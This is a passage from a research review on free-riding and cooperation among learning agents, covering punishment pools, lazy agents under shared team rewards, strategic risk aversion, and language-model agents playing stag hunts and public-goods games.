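The fund could stay solvent even when ordinary free-riders made up as much as half the population, but only once the second-order free-riders had gone. Second-order free-riders were therefore the greater danger to the fund, although they did their share of the original task.

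The model is more informative about how a fund keeps going than about how it starts, because the fines apply everywhere, however few individuals have paid in. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, note that pool punishment rarely emerged in earlier models of very large populations. In their model, a fund that rewarded cooperation allowed pool punishment to emerge, particularly if it also rewarded individuals that paid for punishment. The rewards disappeared once pool punishment had taken over.

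People seem willing to support such a system. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012), participants chose between punishing others themselves and paying into a punishment pool. Most chose the pool when it also punished second-order free-riders, even though they had to pay when nobody was free-riding.

A designer could give learning agents a similar fund by deducting a little reward from each agent that contributes and fining those that don't. Independent learners might learn to contribute more easily than they learn to punish one another, because each would lose reward soon after failing to contribute. But the designer would be supplying the punishment, so the result wouldn't show that agents can organise it themselves.

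### Retaliation and the punishment of cooperators

Most of these models let punishers target only those who fail to contribute. In experiments with people, some non-contributors also punish contributors, which researchers call antisocial punishment (Szolnoki and Perc, 2017, *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*). This makes contributing less attractive. It can be retaliation for an earlier punishment, but it also occurs when there is nothing to retaliate for.

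Szolnoki and Perc simulated four types of individual on a grid: contributors who punished free-riders, free-riders who punished contributors, and contributors and free-riders who did not punish. They played in groups of five, and the game multiplied each group's contributions by r and shared the total equally among its members. Both sides paid the same cost to punish and could impose the same fine.

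With r = 3.8, contributors survived without punishment by forming clusters in which they mostly met one another, and antisocial punishment made little difference. With r = 3, contributors survived only if they also punished free-riders. In a population with only the two punishing types, contributors always died out, whatever the cost of punishing and the size of the fine.

Adding free-riders that don't punish could save the punishing contributors. A free-rider that punishes contributors loses some of its payoff whenever contributors are nearby, while one that doesn't punish keeps all of it. Non-punishing free-riders therefore formed a thin layer around clusters of punishing contributors and kept the punishing free-riders away. The contributors could defeat this layer, and in some conditions they took over the population. Second-order free-riding helped cooperation here because the free-riders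 left the punishment of contributors to others.

Punishment rescues cooperation only if punishers give up a moderate amount of their own payoff. If they give up little compared with the fine they impose, free-riders who punish can wipe out the contributors. If they give up too much, contributors can't sustain punishment. Individuals must also keep the same few neighbours over time. In a population that mixes at random, contributors win only if r is larger than the group size, with or without punishment. Punishment may therefore not protect contributors among agents that roam a map and meet different partners.

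Retaliation is easy in most gridworlds, since an idler has the same beam as a cleaner. The beam can also remove labour that a joint task needs by freezing the agent it hits. Suppose a task needs four of five agents, and the fifth is idling. If the idler zaps a worker in retaliation, only three can work for the next 25 steps and the task fails. Even a justified hit can do harm if the idler was about to start work. Freezing agents is therefore least risky when a task has many spare agents, which is also when free-riding is most tempting. A fine that reduces an agent's reward but leaves it free to move would avoid this problem.

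## Whether a shared reward removes free-riding

Researchers have repeatedly found teams in which one agent does the work and another does almost nothing, even though all the agents share a reward for the team's result. Sharing the reward seems like a simpler remedy than punishment because agents with the same reward have nothing to gain at one another's expense. However, some of the idle agents do benefit from idling, because working has a drawback for them that the shared reward leaves out. Others gain nothing by idling but haven't learned how to help.

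### What the reward leaves out

In the earlier formula for when contributing is worthwhile, success already benefits every agent, so the incentive to free-ride comes from c, the penalty for effort that only the contributor bears. If c is zero and extra workers do no harm, no agent can gain by idling.

Pooling the costs as well as the benefits changes the calculation. If each of N agents learns from the group's average reward, contributing pays when

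b × P(K = M−1) > c / N

When three of five agents are needed, b = 4 and c = 1, a shared reward makes contributing worthwhile if an agent is pivotal more than 5 percent of the time, instead of 25 percent. This happens when each partner contributes between 10 and 90 percent of the time, compared with 29 to 71 percent when each agent bears its own cost. Above 90 percent, another worker adds less to the team's reward than the cost of its work, so idling is also best for the team. The prosocial agents in the stag-hunt experiments learned from this kind of averaged reward.

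*Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) analyses a team that divides its output equally and deducts each member's effort from that member's own share. In a team of six, a member whose work produces 3 gets back only 0.5, which is a loss if the deduction for effort is 1. Equilibrium effort falls as the team grows. Many reinforcement-learning teams instead give every agent the full team reward, so the same work would return 3. An agent then has much less reason to idle, unless the work will get done without it.

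*s³* (2026), a training method for teams of language-model agents, gives the whole team a lower reward when its members use more text. If at least one agent reaches the correct answer, the team earns 1, minus up to a quarter depending on how much of its total text allowance its members used. An idle agent may therefore raise the reward for everyone, if the team solves almost as many problems without it. Suppose four agents each use half their allowance and solve 80 percent of problems, for an average reward of 0.70. If one agent stays silent and the success rate falls only to 78 percent, the average rises to 0.71. If the success rate falls to 75 percent, the average drops to 0.68.

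Agents that care about one another's rewards still have to decide which of them will do the work. Mohamed and colleagues studied agents that kept a record of who had gained before in Escape Room, the game in which three of five agents must pull a lever at a loss to themselves. Each agent pulled the lever on the first step about 35 percent of the time. Exactly three did so in 18 percent of cases, no more often than if they had chosen independently. Keeping the record lowered the group's total reward because the agents failed to coordinate who pulled the lever.

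### Idling with nothing to gain

Working out how much each agent contributed to a shared result is called credit assignment. An independent learner with a shared reward may be walking along a wall when a partner it can't see delivers an object. The reward goes up, and so does the learner's estimate of the value of walking along walls. If the agents in a team of five have equal and independent effects on the team's reward, each causes only a fifth of the variation it learns from. *Causality Detection for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) connects this difficulty to idleness, since agents that misjudge their effect on the team can end up with lazy policies. Its method looks for causal links between what an agent observes and the team's reward, and penalises lazy agents.

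An agent can also learn to idle because its attempts to help hinder the team. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) called this the lazy agent problem and observed it when a single learner controlled two agents. Once one agent had learned something useful, the other's exploration lowered the team's reward, so training discouraged that second agent from exploring.

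Suppose two footballers both learn from the number of goals their team scores. The better player scores with 60 percent of shots and the weaker one with 20 percent. Each time the weaker player takes a shot its partner could have taken, the team scores 0.4 fewer goals on average. The weaker player therefore learns to stop shooting, although with practice it might have become as good as its partner. This fits the definition of free-riding, but the player isn't avoiding any burden.

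Sunehag and colleagues' remedy was to learn a separate value for each agent, with the values adding up to the team's expected reward:

Q(team) ≈ Q₁(agent 1's observations and action) + Q₂(agent 2's observations and action)

Training adjusts both parts using only the team reward. Q₂ depends only on what agent 2 has seen and done, so it can best predict the rewards that agent 2 brings about. In a game called Fetch, the team earns 3 when an agent picks up an object and 5 when it drops the object off. After training, an agent's own value rose just before it dropped off an object, although the team reward did not show which agent had earned it.

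Across seven two-agent tasks, value decomposition did much better than either a single central learner or independent learners with the team reward. But one agent still became lazy in a version of Fetch with one narrow corridor, where agents can easily block each other. Agents that shared a neural network and received a label for their role learned this task perfectly. Sharing a network probably helps because neither agent can fall behind the other. But sharing caused problems in a game where one agent's apples were worth ten times as much as the other's.

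Credit assignment gets harder when a team receives rewards rarely. In *Lazy Agents*, Liu, Pu and colleagues (2023) define a fully lazy agent as one whose actions have no causal effect on external states, which in football could include the position of the ball. Their method encourages agents to influence such states, and it outperformed earlier methods in sparse-reward versions of StarCraft and a football simulator. But an agent can be useful without influencing external states. A guard in the two-door apple room may do its job by standing still while no intruder comes, and a reward for influence could draw it away from its post.

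### A language-model team with one working member

In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found lazy agents in ReMA, a system in which two agents solve mathematics problems through dialogue. A planning agent breaks the problem down and checks progress, while a reasoning agent does the calculations. Both use the same model with different instructions, and the only reward depends on the final answer. After training, the reasoning agent often returned a blank or summarised what the planner had written, leaving the planner to do nearly all the work.

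Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's access to one turn of the dialogue and checking how much its predictions for the next turn changed. The reasoning agent's influence rose slightly at first, then fell towards zero, while the planner's grew. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 75.0 percent before training to 74.4 percent after. Telling the agents not to give trivial replies raised it to 75.6 percent.

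The reasoning agent had no individual penalty to avoid by doing less. Zhang and colleagues trace its laziness partly to a formula that divides the learning signal by the number of turns. If one dialogue reaches the right answer in two turns and another in six, each turn in the shorter dialogue gets three times the weight. Early in training, dialogues with a lazy agent tended to be shorter, so the formula reinforced them more strongly when they succeeded. The same division should also discourage short failures more strongly, although they say the opposite. Their explanation therefore depends on lazy dialogues succeeding often enough.

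Their revised method removes the division and rewards turns that influence what follows. It also trains the reasoning agent to discard its earlier work and start again when that helps. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks for two model sizes.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, trained alone | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Two agents, untrained | 50.2% | 55.4% |
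| Two agents, original training | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Two agents, revised training | 58.4% | 62.5% |

The smaller model scored 52.3 percent with the full method on a set of olympiad problems, 47.9 percent when the researchers kept the division by turns, and 45.3 percent when they left out the reward for influence. Removing the division therefore helps, but it isn't enough to make both agents contribute.

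### Hunting together for separate rewards

In *Sharing is Not Needed* (2021), Zhao, Tang and colleagues trained groups of predators to chase one prey. Each bite had a 20 percent chance of killing the prey, and only a kill brought a reward. Each predator received its own penalty for moving, proportional to the force it used. The researchers varied how the group divided the fixed reward for a kill, from equal shares to the whole reward for the nearest predator.

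Predators that kept their own rewards made more kills as the group grew, and could learn to block the prey's escape as well as chase it. Groups that shared rewards equally did no better with more members, and sometimes did worse. Even a small penalty for moving made predators that shared rewards almost stop moving, while those that kept their own still hunted well at the highest penalty tested.

For example, suppose six predators hunt prey worth 6, and succeed 60 percent of the time if all of them chase it but 55 percent if one stays behind. If they share the reward equally, joining the chase raises a predator's expected reward by only 0.05. If the nearest predator takes everything and each chaser is equally likely to be nearest, joining raises it by 0.6. A penalty of 0.1 for the effort of chasing would therefore make staying behind the better choice under equal shares, but not when the nearest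 predator takes everything. Part of the difference comes from splitting the reward, since joining would add 0.3 if every predator received the full 6 for a kill.

Zhao and colleagues also took successful selfish predators and trained them further with equal shares of the reward. The predators then made far fewer kills, whether or not movement was penalised. The researchers suggest free-riding as a possible cause. But when movement was not penalised, a predator had no penalty to avoid by staying behind, so poor credit assignment seems a better explanation for the decline in that case.

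The experiment is good evidence that selfish agents can hunt together without a shared reward, at least when a single predator can make the kill. During training, however, the learning algorithm gave each predator access to the others' observations, which independent learners don't have. In Tsutsui and colleagues' study, predators divided the work into chasing and blocking only when they shared the reward, so the effect of sharing probably depends on the details of the hunt and the learning method.

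### Training agents not to rely on their partners

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, kept the shared reward and changed how agents respond to uncertainty about their partners. In their games, every agent receives the same reward, minus a deduction for its own effort. They define the degree of free-riding between two agents as the difference between the agents' expected deductions. If one agent's expected deduction is 0.4 and the other's is zero, the degree is 0.4. The degree is zero if both agents do nothing, so the definition measures unequal effort rather than too little effort.

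In their simplest example, both agents receive 1 if at least one of them works, and each agent that works loses 0.4. A worker therefore ends up with 0.6, and an idler with a working partner gets 1, but if both idle they get nothing. This is a two-player volunteer's dilemma. In two of its Nash equilibria, one agent always works while the other always idles. In the third, each agent independently works 60 percent of the time, so neither works in 16 percent of cases.

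Strategic risk aversion means judging each option as if partners might behave worse than they usually do. The further a partner's imagined behaviour departs from its usual behaviour, the less weight the agent gives it. A parameter, τ, sets how cautious the agent is. If the partner works with probability q, the value of idling in the example is

V = −(1/τ) × ln(q × e^(−τ) + 1 − q)

If the partner works 90 percent of the time, the value of free-riding, V, is 0.9 with no risk aversion, 0.84 at τ = 1 and 0.45 at τ = 5. Working is worth 0.6 whatever the partner does, so the agent does better by working once its risk aversion, τ, exceeds about 3.4.

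If the partner always worked, V would stay at 1 for every τ and the agent would keep idling. The agents in Qu and colleagues' model also choose partly at random, so no partner is perfectly reliable. As τ rises, the two free-riding equilibria move closer to the equal one, and past a threshold only the equal one remains.

They proved a more general result for two-agent games in which both agents have the same options and costs. For any gap in effort between the agents, there is a level of risk aversion above which no equilibrium has a larger gap. To guarantee a maximum gap half as large, the theorem requires four times as much risk aversion. It doesn't guarantee that either agent does much work.

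Risk aversion can also increase the total effort. In another of their examples, two robots push an object towards a target, and each loses reward as it uses more force. Without risk aversion, each supplies a third of the force needed, so the object stops short. Moderate risk aversion makes both push harder, and both are best off when each supplies 40 percent. If they are risk-averse enough to supply half each, the object reaches the target, but the extra effort leaves them worse off than with no risk aversion.

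Finding the worst plausible partner exactly would take too much computation, so Qu and colleagues train one. Each agent practises with a second network, the adversary, in its partner's place. The adversary learns to lower the agent's reward but is penalised for departing from the real partner's behaviour. A higher τ reduces that penalty. An agent that has left all the work to its partner loses reward when the adversary stops working, so it has a reason to learn to do the work itself.

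### Finding free-riders through cross-play

The researchers tested the method in a small kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, where two agents carry onions to a pot on a five-by-five grid. Both receive a reward of 1 when either picks up an onion and 10 when either delivers one. Each loses 0.2 for its own moves and 2 for a collision. With ordinary independent training, every run ended with one agent avoiding movement while its partner did most of the work. With the risk-averse method, both agents carried onions, and they received more reward.

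A pair can score well even if one agent idles, because the idler always has the worker it trained with. Qu and colleagues therefore trained 30 pairs with each method and used cross-play, pairing agents from different runs. If the idler is equally likely to be in either position, about a quarter of the new pairs will contain two idlers. In a grid of the scores, pairs of free-riders appeared as low-scoring squares in a checkerboard pattern. The risk-averse agents did about as well with agents from other runs as with their own partners.

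A checkerboard on its own doesn't prove free-riding, since a mix of agents that learned to pass on the left and agents that learned to pass on the right could also produce one. A more direct test would pair each agent with a partner that never moves. A worker would still deliver onions, while an idler would earn almost nothing. This test only works when one agent can do the task alone. In a stag hunt, even an agent willing to hunt the stag would fail with a motionless partner.

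Idling may not have earned an agent the most reward in the kitchen either. Each extra delivery brings both agents a total of 11, enough to offset 55 moves or five collisions. Crossing the small grid takes far fewer moves than that, so an idle agent would probably earn more by carrying onions too, unless the pair kept getting in each other's way. Early collisions may have led one agent to explore less, much as missed shots do for the weaker footballer.

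Risk aversion did not improve training scores in Tag, where two chasers share a reward for catching a runner. Ordinary chasers scored slightly higher than risk-averse ones with the partners and runner they had trained with, but their scores fell sharply with unfamiliar partners or a new runner. The risk-averse chasers were much more consistent. Qu and colleagues describe some of the ordinary chasers as free-riders, though they mention no penalty for moving in Tag. Without one, the chasers don't meet the paper's definition of free-riding, so "lazy" would be a better description. Adding more randomness to ordinary training did not solve the problem in either Tag or the kitchen.

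They also trained pairs of language models to solve school mathematics problems through a three-round debate. Each model first answered alone, then revised its answer twice after seeing what both had written. The first three rows of the table show results for pairs of models of different sizes that had been trained separately with the same method. In these rows, a problem counts as solved only if both models answered correctly. The last two rows show the accuracy of one trained model when paired with an untrained Llama model with one billion parameters.

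| Pairing | Ordinary training | Risk-averse training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B with Qwen 0.6B | 60.5% | 62.2% |
| Qwen 0.6B with Qwen 3B | 57.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen 0.6B with Qwen 4B | 71.1% | 84.8% |
| Qwen 0.6B with untrained Llama | 58.7% | 67.1% |
| Qwen 4B with untrained Llama | 90.1% | 91.7% |

Risk-averse training raised accuracy in every pairing tested, including three more pairs of Qwen models. It had little effect on models' answers before the debate, so the benefit seems to come from handling the partner's mistakes better. This is useful evidence about working with unfamiliar partners, but it is little evidence about free-riding, because answering carried no individual penalty and only joint successes counted, so one model could not do the work for both.

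### When caution stops the work

Also in March 2026, Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues published *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, which reports an experiment where strong risk aversion made agents give up a joint task. The experiment was a stag hunt on a nine-by-nine grid. Two agents each pick up a stag or a hare token and then interact. Each agent gets 4 if both hold stags and 2 if both hold hares. If they hold different tokens, the one with the stag gets nothing and the other gets 2.

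Strongly risk-averse agents settled on hunting hare and earned about 20 per episode as a team. Less risk-averse agents settled on hunting stag and earned about 60, and agents with no risk aversion also learned to hunt stag. When a partner sometimes took a fixed, unhelpful action, the hare hunters lost little, while the stag hunters' rewards fell steeply. The experiment used only one random seed. Gonzales and colleagues define τ inconsistently, since a high τ means more caution in their equations but less in their experiments. The behaviour of the agents with no risk aversion supports the second reading.

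Their result is compatible with Qu and colleagues' theorem, because two agents that both hunt hare have no gap in effort. As τ grows, an agent moves towards whatever gives the best result with the worst possible partner. That means doing the work if one worker is enough, but staying out if the task needs two, because one agent's effort can't make up for a partner that doesn't come.

The same payoffs can produce both effects. Suppose success gives each agent 1, working subtracts 0.4 from an agent's reward, and the partner works 90 percent of the time. The columns below differ only in whether the task needs one worker or two.

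| Risk aversion (τ) | One worker is enough: value of idling, compared with 0.60 for working | Both must work: value of working, compared with 0 for idling |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90, so the agent idles | 0.50, so the agent works |
| 1 | 0.84, so the agent idles | 0.44, so the agent works |
| 5 | 0.45, so the agent works | 0.05, so the agent works |
| 10 | 0.23, so the agent works | −0.17, so the agent idles |

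At τ = 5, the agent works in both tasks. A middle range of τ has this effect whenever working costs less than half the benefit, but the range may be narrow. Here it runs from about 3.4 to 5.7. This assumes the partner's behaviour stays the same. If a task needs both agents to work and both become more cautious, each becomes less reliable, which gives the other more reason not to work.

Larger groups can show both effects in a single task. Suppose a task needs three of five agents to work, success brings each agent a benefit of 1, working has a cost of 0.25, and each of an agent's partners works 90 percent of the time. With no risk aversion, the agent idles because the others will almost certainly succeed without it. At τ = 5 it works because it gives more weight to the chance that one more worker will be needed. At τ = 12 it idles again because it gives so much weight to the chance that the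 task will fail even with its help.

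## Whether language-model agents follow the same pattern

The cautious agents just described learned a single game from scratch. Language models have already been trained on text about stag hunts and free-riders, and they receive the rules and payoffs in a written prompt. In most experiments a model's weights stay fixed while it plays, so it can respond to earlier rounds only because the prompt includes them. Researchers can change its behaviour by rewording the prompt or by training the model further, and the two methods can have quite different effects.

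### A model trained in teams

The best evidence on training comes from *Avalon-M1*, in which Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to run small organisations. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight more copies, with different instructions, as specialists. They share files and a message board, and work on tasks such as building software or betting in simulated markets until they finish or run out of time. The training method adds up the rewards all the copies earned and applies the same learning signal to everything they wrote, without estimating what each copy contributed.

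Teams learned to work fairly well under this arrangement. The trained model scored 39.0 percent on a set of olympiad proofs when it ran as eight specialists, compared with 23.8 percent as a single copy. Much of the advantage came from writing more, since a single copy allowed to write as much text as a team recovered about four fifths of the teams' average gain across benchmarks.

A shared reward can also produce lazy agents, and the training records do not rule this out. Zarov and colleagues estimate that a team with eight specialists took about five times as many turns as a team with one, but wrote only a little over twice as much code. However, many of the tasks needed a fixed amount of code, and output grew faster with team size in open-ended tasks. Specialists also became more helpful. The share of teams in which one specialist planned or offered to help another rose from 10 percent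 towards 60 percent.

The researchers then tested ten versions of the model, saved between steps 50 and 200 of training, in games that were not used in training. In the stag hunt and the public-goods game, each agent had its own payoffs, unlike in training.

### Caution in the stag hunt

Eight agents chose between stag and hare in each of three rounds, and the hunt succeeded if at least six chose stag. During training, the share choosing stag fell from 98 to 56 percent, and the average number of successful rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47.

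Agents in the same group apparently tended to make the same choice. If each agent had independently chosen stag 56 percent of the time, about 24 percent of rounds would have succeeded, but 49 percent did. One likely reason is that agents respond to the previous round. Zarov and colleagues quote two agents from games where only four of the eight agents chose stag in the first round. Both then chose hare, reasoning that a jump from four to six was unlikely.

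This may be a reasonable choice. If each of the other seven agents chooses stag half the time, at least five of them do so in about 23 percent of rounds. Hare gave a reward of 4, so if a failed hunt gives nothing, the reward for a successful one would have to be about 18 to make stag worth trying again. A gridworld learner with the same experience would also learn to choose hare more often. Training could have made the model more hesitant in the first round or quicker to give up after a failure, but the overall figures don't distinguish between these effects.

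The agents' stated reasons point to caution. At step 50, 84 percent of them mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff, and from step 150 onwards at least 96 percent did. Openly self-interested language did not become more common. Agents also wrote more before choosing, about 1,100 words, up from 700. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its choice, but here the reasoning and the choices agree, and the obstacle seems to be fear rather than greed, in the terms used earlier.

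### Giving with and without punishment

In the public-goods game, agents could also gain by keeping their tokens while others gave. Average giving went up and down during training.

| Version of the model | Share of tokens given, no punishment |
|---|---|
| Step 50 | 49% |
| Step 100 | 81% |
| Step 150 | 31% |
| Step 200 | 51% |

Every version gave generously in the first round, but in later versions, giving declined as the game went on. From step 150 onwards, nobody gave anything in the final round of 71 percent of games, compared with 23 percent at step 100.

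When the game included a punishment stage, agents gave 94 to 97 percent of their tokens at every point in training. This fits the view that cooperation depends on punishment, although the size of the effect varied. Punishment raised giving by about 65 percentage points at step 150 but only about 15 at step 100, when agents already gave most of their tokens without it. Learners in the gridworld experiments had to be hit before they learned that idling was risky, but the language model gave nearly everything in the earliest version tested, presumably because it could work out the purpose of punishment from the rules or from text about such games in its training data.

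A fishing game with a shared stock gave a similar result. Agents asked for between 1.00 and 1.06 times the sustainable catch at every stage of training, and the stock never collapsed. Agents were told the sustainable catch, whereas those in the apple gridworlds have to learn the limit by repeatedly running out of apples. The fishing result therefore shows that the model kept to a stated limit, which is easier than discovering one.

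### Volunteers and rival teams

Another game put eight agents in a crew that was running out of air. Two had to leave, apparently to their deaths, so that the other six could survive. This is a public good that needs two of the eight agents to contribute, but contributing requires an unusually large sacrifice. A purely self-interested agent never gains by leaving, even when the others' survival depends on it, because it won't be there to benefit.

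Enough agents nevertheless left in all 270 runs up to step 190. Early on, too many agents volunteered, with an average of 0.73 unnecessary deaths per run at step 50. From step 150 onwards the average fell to between 0.03 and 0.30, so the model became better at sending the right number. Crews often drew lots, and the share of chosen agents that complied rose from 61 percent to a peak of 77 percent.

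At step 200 the arrangement failed in two of 30 runs. Most of the agents chosen by lot declined to leave, nobody else volunteered and the air ran out. One agent offered to leave if the group thought it should, then stayed because the group never decided. This closely resembles the volunteer's dilemma, but two failures are weak evidence that training had made the model less willing to leave. If failures were equally likely at all ten stages, two would occur at the same stage about one time in ten.

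In the last game, agents in two rival teams could keep tokens, give them to their own team, spend them against the other team or put them in a pool that benefited all eight agents. At step 50 they spent 56 percent of their tokens to harm the other team. This fell to about 2 percent by steps 150 to 165, then rose to between 10 and 12 percent. The agents kept most of the freed tokens or gave them to their own team, and they never put more than 1 percent of their tokens in the common pool.

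Zarov and colleagues conclude that rewarding the model for teamwork made its cooperation more conditional, rather than simply making the model more selfish or more devoted to its group. Cooperation stayed high when the game enforced it or rewarded it quickly, and declined when it depended on trusting others.

### Which part of the training mattered

Since Zarov and colleagues compared versions of one model on the same games, a change in the prompt can't explain the trends. But they did not train a second model to do the same training tasks alone, using the same amount of computing. Without that control, the decline in stag hunting could come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from teams or shared rewards. The earliest version tested had already had 50 steps of team training, so we don't know how the model played before that training began.

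The training could have encouraged caution directly, because for tasks such as maximising wealth over a long period, the researchers used a learning rule meant to make agents more risk-averse. The rule comes close to maximising the logarithm of wealth, so a large loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. A model that has learned to avoid ruin in betting markets may well prefer a guaranteed hare. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but it is at least as plausible as the one based on the shared reward.

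Changes in public-goods giving are another reason not to blame the shared reward too quickly. Giving rose by 32 percentage points, fell by 50 and then partly recovered, even though the reward was shared throughout.

### Similar hunts with different prompts

Experiments that don't change a model's weights produce differences just as large. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) ran a stag hunt that succeeded only if all four players chose stag. Each player then scored 10, while a player who chose hare scored 3 whatever the others did. In groups of four different models, no model chose stag. Ten copies of a small model did much better in Ilami and Heydari's hunt, even though it needed all ten.

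| | Madmoun and Lahlou | Ilami and Heydari | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunters needed | 4 of 4 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 5 |
| How often each other hunter must choose stag | 67% | 94.5% | 39% |
| What the prompt emphasises | maximising one's own score; hare is safe | everyone earns far more if the group hunts stag | helping the group reach the best equilibrium |
| Group | four different models | ten copies of one model | five copies of one model |
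| Result | no stag choices | 81% to 94% of the maximum reward | 97% of hunts succeeded, with one agent's choices reversed |

The two figures for Ilami and Heydari's groups are for agents that saw none of one another's individual choices and agents that saw all of them. A group that always hunted hare would have earned 60 percent of the maximum.

If payoffs alone determined behaviour, the four-player hunt should have been much easier to start than the ten-player one. The wording of the prompts is a likely explanation, since Madmoun and Lahlou told agents that their sole objective was their personal score. But the groups also differed in how closely related their models were. Copies of one model that read the same prompt will often make the same choice, which makes them reliable partners without any learning. Madmoun and Lahlou's results support this. When they replaced four unrelated models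 with two related pairs and kept the same instructions, stag choices rose from zero to 52 percent.

The agents in *Avalon-M1* were also copies of one model and still came to avoid the stag, so similarity between agents isn't enough to make them cooperate. None of these experiments changes only the wording, so nobody yet knows how much of the difference the wording explains.

### One word before the hunt

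Madmoun and Lahlou then let each player send the others a single word before each round. The word was not binding, but stag choices rose from 0 to 96.7 percent among the four different models and from 52 to 100 percent among the related pairs. Two other models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, showed the same pattern.

A message can be believable in this game because players have little reason to lie. A player that plans to hunt hare gets 3 whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by luring them to the stag. Language models also already share the meaning of a word like "stag", whereas gridworld agents would have to learn what a signal means before it could help them coordinate. A single message can therefore get language models to start coordinating, which independent learners may never manage to do.

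Talking helped less in Madmoun and Lahlou's public-goods game, where free-riders have a reason to mislead others. Four players received 20 tokens in each of ten rounds. The game multiplied their contributions by 1.6 and divided the total equally, so a contributor got back only 0.4 of each token contributed. Players could then spend tokens on punishment, and each token spent took three from the target. The last column shows what the same contributions would have earned without punishment.

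| Before each round | Share contributed | Average payoff | Payoff without punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 48% | 184 | 258 |
| One word each | 71% | 128 | 285 |

The groups that talked contributed more but earned less. Players would have earned 200 each by keeping all their tokens and punishing no one, so the losses from punishment exceeded the gains from cooperation. Madmoun and Lahlou write that players who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. Punishment losses could in principle also have exceeded the gains in Zarov and colleagues' game with punishment, where high contributions don't by themselves show that the group was better off.

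These players punished at an immediate loss to themselves, which Dasgupta and Musolesi's learners did not do. One agent spent a token to punish the lowest contributor, who had given 10 tokens when others gave 12 to 15, and justified this as a way to sustain cooperation. Language models may therefore start punishing more readily than those learners but have more trouble judging when it is worthwhile.

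Madmoun and Lahlou also tried a multiplier of 4. Contributions reached 100 percent with messages and 55 percent without. With four players, however, this multiplier returns each contributed token to its owner in full, so players gain nothing by free-riding. The result shows that messages can help a group agree to cooperate when cooperating requires no sacrifice, as in a stag hunt.

### Lessons written into the prompt

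In another experiment, some groups played three simpler games before the ten-round public-goods game. Two were versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and all three were short enough to favour defection. After each game, a separate language model wrote up the strategic lessons, and the researchers added them to the players' later prompts.

Players with these lessons averaged 154 tokens in the final game, compared with 212 for players that went straight to it. Players that played the same sequence of games but got bland advice, such as to consider their options carefully, averaged 251, so it was the lessons themselves that lowered the average. In 62 percent of the reasoning that Madmoun and Lahlou coded, players carried over pessimism from the earlier games, for example by defecting at once because they expected everyone else to.

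This looks a lot like the gridworld agents that tried a joint task too early and gave up on it, but the model's weights had not changed. Deleting a few sentences from the prompt would remove the pessimism, while a gridworld agent would need many successful attempts to raise its low estimates. Because a few sentences of context can produce pessimistic reasoning, such reasoning alone can't show that training has made a model less cooperative.

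### Seeing what the others did

Language-model agents also respond strongly to what they see others do. Ilami and Heydari ran groups of ten agents for 20 rounds and varied how many peers each agent could observe. All the agents received the same instructions and a summary of the group's result.

Extra information made no statistically significant difference in the stag hunt, but it was harmful in a public-goods game. Each agent could contribute up to 20 tokens per round, and each contributed token returned half a token to the giver and five tokens to the group as a whole. The groups' total rewards imply that agents contributed about 66 percent of their tokens when they couldn't observe individual peers, and about 29 percent when they could observe all of them. Ilami and Heydari attribute the drop to agents imitating the behaviour they saw, which in this game spread low contributions.

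A second public good paid nothing until the group's total contributions reached 800 tokens, then paid every agent 40 in each remaining round. Information could help agents coordinate to reach the target, but it could also spread free-riding. As the researchers added information, rewards fell, rose and fell again, and were lowest when every agent could see all the others.

Who observed whom also mattered. With a fixed number of observation links, groups divided into two clusters with a narrow bridge between them did worst in both public-goods games. In many evolutionary models, clusters help because they protect contributors from free-riders. The results probably differ because individuals in those models copy neighbours that earn more, while these agents could see one another's actions but not their payoffs, and so copied whatever was common. All of these results come from one small model,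 Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and stronger models may imitate less.

Liu and colleagues tested what happens when agents see false information. In groups drawn from seven models, a program secretly reversed some agents' choices. If an affected agent chose stag, the others saw it report hare, and the game counted it as a hare hunter. The table shows the results for groups of five in which three had to choose stag for the hunt to succeed.

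| Agents with reversed choices | Rounds with enough stag choices before reversal | Rounds in which the hunt succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97% | 97% |
| 4 of 5 | 78% | 12% |

Most of the collapse follows directly from reversing four stag choices, which leaves at most one hunter. But the agents also responded to the reports. An agent that saw only stag reports was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag than one that saw only hare reports. A simple rule of choosing stag whenever the share of stag reports is above the level at which the hunt is worthwhile matched about 83 percent of choices. For the smallest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, it matched only about 62 percent.

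Agents whose choices the program left alone often kept hunting even when choosing hare would have earned them more. In groups where the program reversed the choices of four of the five agents, the remaining agent averaged 1.44 per round, although hare guaranteed 2. These agents may have kept hunting partly because they were instructed to help the group coordinate. The games also lasted at most four rounds, which gave agents little time to learn that the hunt usually failed.

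### Reasoning, free-riding and enforceable agreements

A model's prior training may also affect how much it cooperates. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues linked training in step-by-step reasoning to more free-riding. In *CoopEval* (2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues told six models to maximise their own points in four one-off games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public-goods game. All the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned before answering. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but it free-rode in roughly 80 percent of its public-goods choices.

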